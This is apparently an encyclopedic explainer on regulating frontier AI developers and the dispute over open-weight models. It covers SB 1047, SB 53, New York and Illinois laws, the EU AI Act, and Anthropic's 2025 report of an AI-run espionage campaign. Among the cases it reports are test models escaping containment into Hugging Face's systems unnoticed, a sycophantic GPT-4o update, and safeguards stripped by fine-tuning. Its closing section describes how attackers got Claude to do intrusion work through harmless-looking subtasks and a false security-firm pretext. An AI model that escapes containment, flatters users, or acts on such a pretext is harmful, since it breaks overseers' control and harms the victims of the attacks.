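# AI safety incidents, regulation of frontier developers, and the dispute over open-weight bans

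## Frontier developers, open-weight models and the two arguments about regulation

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and the companies have disagreed about whether and how strictly the law should regulate these developers. The disagreement intensifies when a developer discloses a safety incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, escapes control, or is seriously misused. Some people then call for binding rules. Others answer that such rules would protect the companies they target and harm open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

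"Frontier" has no fixed boundary, so lawmakers who want to regulate only the top of the industry have to set one using proxies such as the amount of training computation (10^26 operations, for example), the company's revenue, or its spending. A frontier developer's models can also be open or closed. OpenAI sells access to its best models and has released the weights of smaller ones.

### What changes when a developer releases the weights

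A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, puts the cost of producing a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing.

Developers can grant different degrees of access to their models. They keep some models in-house and offer others through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney, or through an API, an interface that lets customers' own programs send requests to the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the company's servers. All of these models are closed. A model is open-weight once its developer posts the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and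 the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves that term for releases that include the training code and data under a permissive licence. Meta releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without the training code, so users can run and alter them but could not rebuild them from scratch. Politicians and company heads mostly ignore the distinction, so "open source" in the quotations below generally means open-weight.

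A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual misuse, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

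Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. Some are separate programs that filter a model's inputs and outputs, and a person running the model at home can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can undo those. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and conclude that a defence can at best make such tampering onerous. In research that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, keeping dangerous material out of the training data was ten times more effective at preventing hostile fine-tuning than adding defences after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take so much hardware and skill to run and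 retrain that the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Several of these researchers work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

In return, users get control and often a lower price. They can keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt a model to a minority language or a medical specialty, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides, because released weights cannot be recalled. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, a July 2026 editorial, argues that a country that depends on one foreign supplier can lose its AI overnight.

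*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. So when a closed model does something alarming, it is reasonable to expect a company outside American jurisdiction to release a downloadable model with similar abilities within a year.

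### The licensing debate of 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he also asked for independent audits and for tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can replicate itself and escape. He thought a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needs a licence, but that a capability threshold would be more accurate, and gave the ability to help create novel biological agents as one example. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, and less of it on startups and open-source projects, though these would still have to "comply with things". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist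 who also favoured licensing, warned at the hearing of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate, in this case by imposing burdens that only large companies could bear. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, doubted that a new agency was necessary and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Altman later became less supportive of regulation. Fortune (2025) contrasted this testimony with his return to the Senate two years later, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

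By the autumn, critics were accusing AI companies and their leaders of what Marcus had warned about. Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was releasing its Llama models for download. On October 29, 2023, he wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post that DailyAI reproduced. He added that scientists who warned of catastrophe were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and educator, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He called compulsory licensing a "colossally dumb idea", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Ng's letter that November, *Keep Open Source Free!*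 (2023), proposed, much as IBM had in May, regulating applications, such as a medical device that talks to patients, and leaving the underlying model alone.

### The case for binding rules

The argument for regulation rests on four premises, some better supported than others: incidents reveal real hazards, developers cannot be relied on to police themselves, outsiders lack the information to check on them, and binding duties would reduce the harm.

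It is now hard to deny that the hazards are real. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under internal test broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed for several days. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who found that hackers had used DeepSeek's open-weight model against organisations in 14 countries. A separate and harder question is how much a downloadable model adds to what such attackers could do anyway, which is its marginal risk. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, so that incident is relevant to open weights only because downloadable models are expected to catch up.

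The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Their published safety frameworks differ widely, and there is no standard outside audit of whether companies follow them. Some companies have shown restraint. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release because of its cyber abilities, and the Chinese company Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. But Tencent acted after Beijing had proposed an export ban on AI tools for certain kinds of attack, so its decision is at least as much evidence that pressure works as that companies restrain themselves.

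The premise about information seems the most secure. According to the same report, policymakers have limited information about how developers test and monitor their models and how well the safeguards work. This premise also supports the mildest remedy, a duty to disclose, which would address the lack of information directly.

The argument for binding duties is weakest on whether they reduce harm. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's framework law are so recent that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* declines to judge their effect on risk. A law also needs someone able to enforce it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing and wanted regulation, warned the witnesses that without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around" any new agency. Someone can therefore accept that the hazards are real and the companies too secretive, but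 still doubt that a licence would have prevented a given incident.

### Motive, content and effect

Opponents tend to make a single charge, that the big labs are using safety to kill open source. This charge combines three claims that require different evidence.

The claim about motive is that leading labs want open-weight models restricted. Evidence for it would be lobbying records, internal documents, or candid remarks. Fortune (2023) quotes one such remark from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who called open-sourcing very powerful AI "a bad idea" and conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". But he was explaining why OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its own work, not asking the state to stop others. Public statements since then point the other way, though such statements are easy to make. Perrigo reports that Amodei said in July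 2026 that he had never advocated a ban on open weights and would not support one, and that OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter against a ban. The Hindustan Times editorial observes that the critics have interests of their own, because Meta's free models undercut its closed rivals and Nvidia sells more chips when there are many small builders.

The claim about content is that the labs' proposals, or the bills before legislatures, do restrict open weights. This has to be checked measure by measure, and some measures plainly spare them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule limited where companies could export or store the weights of powerful closed models but exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The voluntary review scheme that the White House agreed on in August 2026 covers closed models and disclaims any restriction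 on open ones after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A rule can also restrict open weights without mentioning them. Tse and colleagues point out that many safety protocols assume the developer can control access, monitor use or roll back a release. If a law made those steps compulsory for every model, developers of open-weight models could not comply.

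The claim about effect is that the rules would entrench today's leading developers, whatever anyone intended. The relevant evidence is what compliance costs, who can afford it, and what happened to competition in other regulated industries. The Hindustan Times editorial makes this claim. It accepts Amodei's statement that he opposes a ban, but objects that his remedies (chip controls, mandatory testing, and action against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs) "favour whoever already owns the compute".

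Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. A company may privately want its open rivals gone yet lobby for a bill that ends up exempting them. A government may restrict open weights without any lab asking it to. Ng's November 2023 letter described a faction in Washington that wanted to slow open releases to keep them from adversaries, a motive unrelated to OpenAI's market share. A testing rule proposed in good faith and worded the same for everybody may still burden a company of ten people more than one of five thousand. Regulation can even put incumbents at a disadvantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that leaving open models out of the August 2026 scheme could give Chinese developers a "boost". Whether Altman or Amodei is sincere and whether a rule would be expensive are therefore separate questions.

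### Five measures that people call a ban

The claim about content is hard to assess partly because disputants use "ban" for measures that differ a great deal.

| Measure | What the law would do | What remains lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | Forbid developers to publish a model's weights | Hosted access to the same model |
| Ban on use | Forbid people or companies to run or host a model | Publishing the weights, at least elsewhere |
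| Ban by country of origin | Forbid or license models from particular countries or firms | Open-weight models from everywhere else |
| Testing condition | Require tests before release | Release, if the model passes or if the result is only advisory |
| Reporting duty | Require companies to disclose incidents, tests or the models they use | Release and use |

A ban on release has to come early because it cannot affect weights already in circulation. Once the weights are out, a government can only restrict their use, and it would have to find the users. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models at all. The nearest thing to a restriction on release in late 2026 came from China. Ding and Anderson describe a draft by its Ministry of Commerce that could limit the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad. Meanwhile, Alibaba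 released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights.

American proposals have mostly concerned where a model comes from. Axios lists several that officials considered: putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence; letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches; and issuing an advisory that would discourage their use. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes sanctions, warnings and liability as measures that could together become an "effective ban". That may be right as a forecast of their combined effect, but a security warning alone is not a ban. None of the listed measures would apply to American open-weight models.

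Testing conditions are the most contested of the five. In a July 2026 statement, Amodei called for government tests of every model above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release. Whether that amounts to a ban depends on what happens to a model that fails, and on whether an open-weight model could ever pass if testers assume its safeguards can be removed.

Critics can treat even a reporting requirement like a ban. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a rule that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, and described the idea as part of a "name and shame" campaign. Two days later, the investor David Friedberg said on the *All-In* podcast that restricting or even labeling open source would create "a regulated monopoly for the closed source products", as transcribed in Freedom Bunker's *All-In Shreds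 White House Plan To Shame Open-Source AI Users* (2026). He may be right that companies would drop Chinese models rather than admit to using them, and data on what companies did after such a rule took effect could test that prediction. But under the rule Reuters described, every model would remain legal to download and run.

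## California's SB 1047 and the laws enacted since

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, was the first major test of the claim that a frontier safety bill would end open release. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. "I support open source," Wiener told a sceptical crowd at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Much of the best-known criticism concerns earlier drafts, so this section starts with the version that reached Newsom.

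### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer itself if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. Meta's largest open-weight model that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the bill would not have covered it.

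SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to guard against "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model doing, with little human oversight, what would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a version of the marginal-risk test.

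Before training began, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch. Early wording did not make clear whose copies had to stop running. The final definition covered the training run, the model, and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so a developer did not have to be able to shut down a copy on a stranger's computer.

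The rules on release had no such limit. A developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained that the model or a derivative would do so. The assessment also had to consider what other people might do to the model later, including removing its safeguards. Read literally, the definition of a derivative leaves out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which would be nearly all fine-tuned copies. That looks like a drafting slip, and it would have given developers limited protection, because the original model could still have materially enabled the harm.

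If a developer broke these rules, the attorney general could have sued for damages and an injunction. Civil penalties for breaching the main safety duties would have applied only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. Before holding a developer liable for a catastrophe, a court would have considered whether the company had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of companies that had similar models. But the bill would have voided contract terms that shifted liability to users, so an open-weight licence could not have passed it on to whoever downloaded the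 model.

Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

### Which objections fit

Meta had the most obvious stake in open weights. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted a letter to Wiener from Rob Sherman, one of Meta's privacy executives, who wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required companies to meet standards that did not exist. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to the kill switch, the criminal penalties, and the threshold, which it called arbitrary and shifting and said would catch startups. It also thought the bill favoured closed models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in an August 2024 essay for Fortune that developers would hesitate to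 build on a downloaded model if somebody could shut it down, that the original developer could not foresee every misuse, and that university research would suffer.

Critics with less obvious self-interest also worried about the bill's effect on open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they shared his goals but that the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Representative Zoe Lofgren, in a letter posted by the House Science Committee Democrats, favored monitoring open-weight models for emerging risks over restricting them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that developers might be unable to meet the requirements because of how open-source models change.

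The objections to the kill switch do not apply to the final text. It would not have required anyone to disable a model that a researcher had downloaded, or required the developer to be able to do so. Part of the shutdown requirement remained in the rules for large computing clusters. Operators would have had to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, whatever model the customer was running. This would have affected very large cloud customers and hardly anyone in a university.

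Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about criminal penalties does not match the bill either, because the enforcement section contains only civil ones. The firm's point about startups is mostly wrong. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the bill would still have covered only startups that spent more than $100 million training one model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's covered model. Some startups do spend that much, but they are not small firms.

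Meta's complaint about missing standards has more merit. "Reasonable care" had no settled meaning for frontier models in 2024, and the bill referred developers to industry best practice and to guidance that agencies had not yet written. In negligence law, courts often define the standard case by case, but a company deciding whether to release a model would have had to guess what the standard required. The vagueness would have affected closed and open developers alike.

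The strongest objection to the bill concerns modified copies. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described both the shutdown duty and liability as limited to models that developers "directly control". That is right about shutdown but understates the liability, since the duty of care at release had no such limit. An open-weight developer cannot recall its model to correct mistakes, as a closed developer can, so it has to get everything right before release. The same legal standard would therefore have been harder for it to meet, and Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill favoured closed models in this respect.

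The effect would have depended on the model. A developer could have released a model after testing and paperwork if, even with its safeguards removed, it could not help much with mass-casualty weapons or infrastructure attacks. Otherwise, the developer would have had a strong legal reason to keep the weights private. SB 1047 could therefore have stopped the release of some highly capable open-weight models, though it would not have ended open release. Supporters of the bill should accept that description, because preventing such releases was part of its purpose.

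Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which weakens the theory that the big closed labs wanted the bill in order to crush open competitors. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google and Microsoft, along with Meta, were vocal opponents and sent lawmakers long letters about it. OpenAI said that Congress should handle the subject. Anthropic gave the bill qualified support. It asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

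### Newsom's veto

Newsom's main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of by risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anybody was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He did not mention open source or the kill switch. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

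Newsom's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the industry's. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a risk-based law might need to cover more developers than SB 1047 did, including many that release their weights. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* attributes the veto to concerns about the kill switch. Newsom had certainly heard those concerns, and they may have influenced him, but he did not give them as reasons for the veto.

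A year later to the day, he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold.

### SB 53 and its narrower duties

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group on frontier models led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and marginal risk. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted some of the report's recommendations and dropped most of SB 1047's contentious provisions.

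The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law leaves the framework's content to them. Smaller frontier developers must publish a much less detailed report, with items such as the model's release date and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

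SB 53 has no shutdown duty, no general duty of care and no ban on releasing a risky model. It also does not exempt open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying", so posting the weights triggers the same report as launching a chatbot. The framework must describe how the company protects weights from theft, but only unreleased weights, so this requirement does not conflict with deliberate publication. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it modestly does not become a frontier developer, because they have used far less than the necessary computing power.

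An open-weight developer can therefore comply with SB 53 and still release its model, provided its framework doesn't promise safeguards it can't maintain after release. A company that promised in its framework to monitor every user for misuse, then posted the weights, would violate that framework and could face a penalty.

The narrowing also reduced what the state will learn about incidents. SB 1047 counted as an incident any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, a model acting on its own, escaped weights or a serious failure of controls. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to the weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and deception of the developer by a model outside a test if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Many near misses will not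 qualify. New York and Illinois later copied the definition and shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but this will make little difference if few incidents qualify.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began much closer to SB 1047. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model it judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that the bill covered companies that spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model into a smaller one. That clause might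 have mattered to developers of open-weight models, since distillation is a common way to make a capable model that ordinary users can run.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, removes the release ban, the distillation clause and the annual audit, and follows SB 53 closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host, use or build on other people's models are not frontier developers.

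Hochul's signing memo acknowledged that the original developer of an open-weight model may know little about an incident involving a version that an unaffiliated third party has modified. She wrote that the developer's report could explain the limits of its knowledge. The reporting section of the amended law contains no such provision, but it allows developers to amend a report as they learn more, which partly serves the same purpose.

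Unlike California, New York bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the new oversight office's costs. In the statement, the company mainly has to say who it is, who owns it and whom the office should contact. The section does not require the office to approve a model, although the filing requirement resembles a licence. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

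Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It requires an annual independent audit, as SB 1047 and earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have done. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check whether it has followed its framework and the law's other transparency requirements, and the developer must publish the report with redactions. The auditor does not certify that the model is safe, so an open-weight model cannot fail merely because users can remove its safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as having no equivalent in California or New York law.

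### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws with an explicit exemption for open-source models, but it also has the most demanding requirements for the largest open-weight models. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must ordinarily prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts developers from this requirement if they publish the model's weights, together with information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

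Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model with public weights does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption if its licence restricts use, for instance to non-commercial projects or to companies below a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence probably fails this test because it requires companies with very large user bases to ask for permission.

The exemption also ends where the Act presumes "systemic risk", at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds. Every developer above the EU threshold must evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, whether or not it releases the weights. A developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold that do. Just Security criticizes both the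 Act and its voluntary guidance for not specifying how much mitigation is enough. Meta's objection to SB 1047 therefore applies to open weights here too, because a developer has to decide before release what will satisfy a regulator and cannot add safeguards to other people's copies later.

Developers have continued to release large open-weight models since the duties took effect in August 2025, which is some evidence against calling the Act a ban. This evidence is still weak because the Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions until August 2026.

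As of December 2026, the main provisions compare as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | All general-purpose models; added duties from a presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
| Open weights | No exemption; release requires a transparency report | Same as California | Same as California | Partial exemption under a free licence; none for systemic-risk models |
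| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay", for systemic-risk models |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No annual audit; the Commission can evaluate a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
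| Date of effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### Why the opposition shrank

SB 53 drew less opposition mainly because it required less of developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, lists the concessions to opponents. Lawmakers dropped an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, kept assessments of internal models confidential, and narrowed some incident categories to events that cause actual harm.

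The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so for many of them the remaining duties mostly made an existing practice mandatory. Li's role probably helped as well. She had been among the best-known academic critics of SB 1047, and Wiener could now cite recommendations from a group she had led. Her influence is hard to separate from that of the weaker text, but the concessions look like the larger cause, since they removed the provisions that opponents had attacked.

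The committee's analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter, along with labour, civil society and AI safety groups, but some opposition remained. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill. Three other industry associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. According to the analysis, some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

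Leading the Future, a political action committee with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI itself and Anthropic both welcomed the version of the act that Hochul agreed to, while asking for a federal law. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to the software vendor Airia (2026), even though it included the audit requirement that California had dropped. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice that accompanies the rules for general-purpose models, but Meta refused.

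Closed developers were more willing to support the later laws than they had been to support SB 1047, and Meta remained the most reluctant of the large companies in Europe. The American laws that the closed developers accepted had dropped the duties that most threatened open weights, though companies trying to eliminate open competitors would probably have wanted to keep those duties. Critics can still read the support as evidence that the closed labs had found rules that suited them, and whether the rules entrench them in some other way depends on compliance costs. Anthropic's support for state laws revived the accusation of regulatory capture. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing it by frightening people.

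## Anthropic's November 2025 report of an AI-run espionage campaign

On November 13, 2025, a month after Sacks's accusation, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of the steps in a spying operation. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded the same day by calling for AI regulation. Yann LeCun, who was still at Meta, told Murphy he had fallen for a scheme to kill open source.

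### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation, which the company detected in mid-September, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic did not name the victims. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

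The hackers worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software with little supervision. They chose the targets, then used their own software to feed Claude small technical jobs that each looked harmless. They told the model it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Claude surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data it extracted by intelligence value. In a summary post, Anthropic estimated that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, including whether to move from surveying a network to attacking it and which data to take.

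Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That figure is a share of tasks and does not show how much the human share mattered. People had built the attack software, picked the victims and approved each escalation. Claude also made things up, such as reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic initially wrote in its summary post that the model made thousands of requests per second. It corrected this the day after publication to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

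Others soon described the operation in stronger or weaker terms than Anthropic had. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director that Claude had executed 80 to 90% of the operation "without any human involvement". The headline of the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a description that fits the evidence better.

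After detecting the operation, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it. The company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the classifiers that flag malicious use and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Murphy, LeCun and the October dispute

Murphy wrote that AI would "destroy us" if "we don't make AI regulation a national priority tomorrow", in a post that Common Dreams reproduced. He did not mention open-weight models or say what the regulation should contain. LeCun replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". He wrote that Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence", as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

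LeCun had said much the same about Amodei in 2023, and by November 2025 the White House was saying it too. On October 14, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder and head of policy Jack Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

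Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder reports his argument that Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and that it would have preferred a single federal standard. He compared disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry. He warned that without such rules, the country might end up with the reactive regulation that he thought had held back nuclear power. *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* reports that under Amodei, the company publicly stressed where it agreed with the administration. But Sacks was still attacking Amodei the following summer for wanting what he called a "DMV for AI" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

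Sacks and LeCun both spoke of regulatory capture, but Sacks was worried about startups and LeCun about open-source models. Clark had the stronger argument about startups, since SB 53's revenue threshold exempts them from most of its duties. Revenue thresholds do not address LeCun's concern, because some of the companies that release open weights, including Meta, are very large.

### What Anthropic asked for

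The model in this incident was closed. In its report, Anthropic recommended that security teams try using AI for defence, that developers keep investing in safeguards, and that companies share information about threats. It did not ask for legislation or any limit on open weights.

On December 2, 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, cited the campaign before a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he asked for stricter controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on Chinese companies' access to American frontier models, and voluntary international standards for "trusted AI". Two weeks later Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified to two House subcommittees. According to the official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum,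 AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he asked Congress to give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models under voluntary agreements. He also asked for transparency standards for the largest developers, better channels for sharing threat information, and chip controls. Neither man proposed restricting the release of model weights.

LeCun was wrong about what Anthropic proposed but had a better case about the likely effects, at least for Chinese models. Chip controls are meant to slow down the Chinese companies that make most of the capable open-weight models. Chhabra also said that a natural outcome of his voluntary standards would be "a stronger preference for transparent American AI models" in allied countries, and Anthropic sells such models. None of this would regulate open source out of existence, and American open-weight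 developers might gain from it, but it would favour Anthropic over some of its open competitors.

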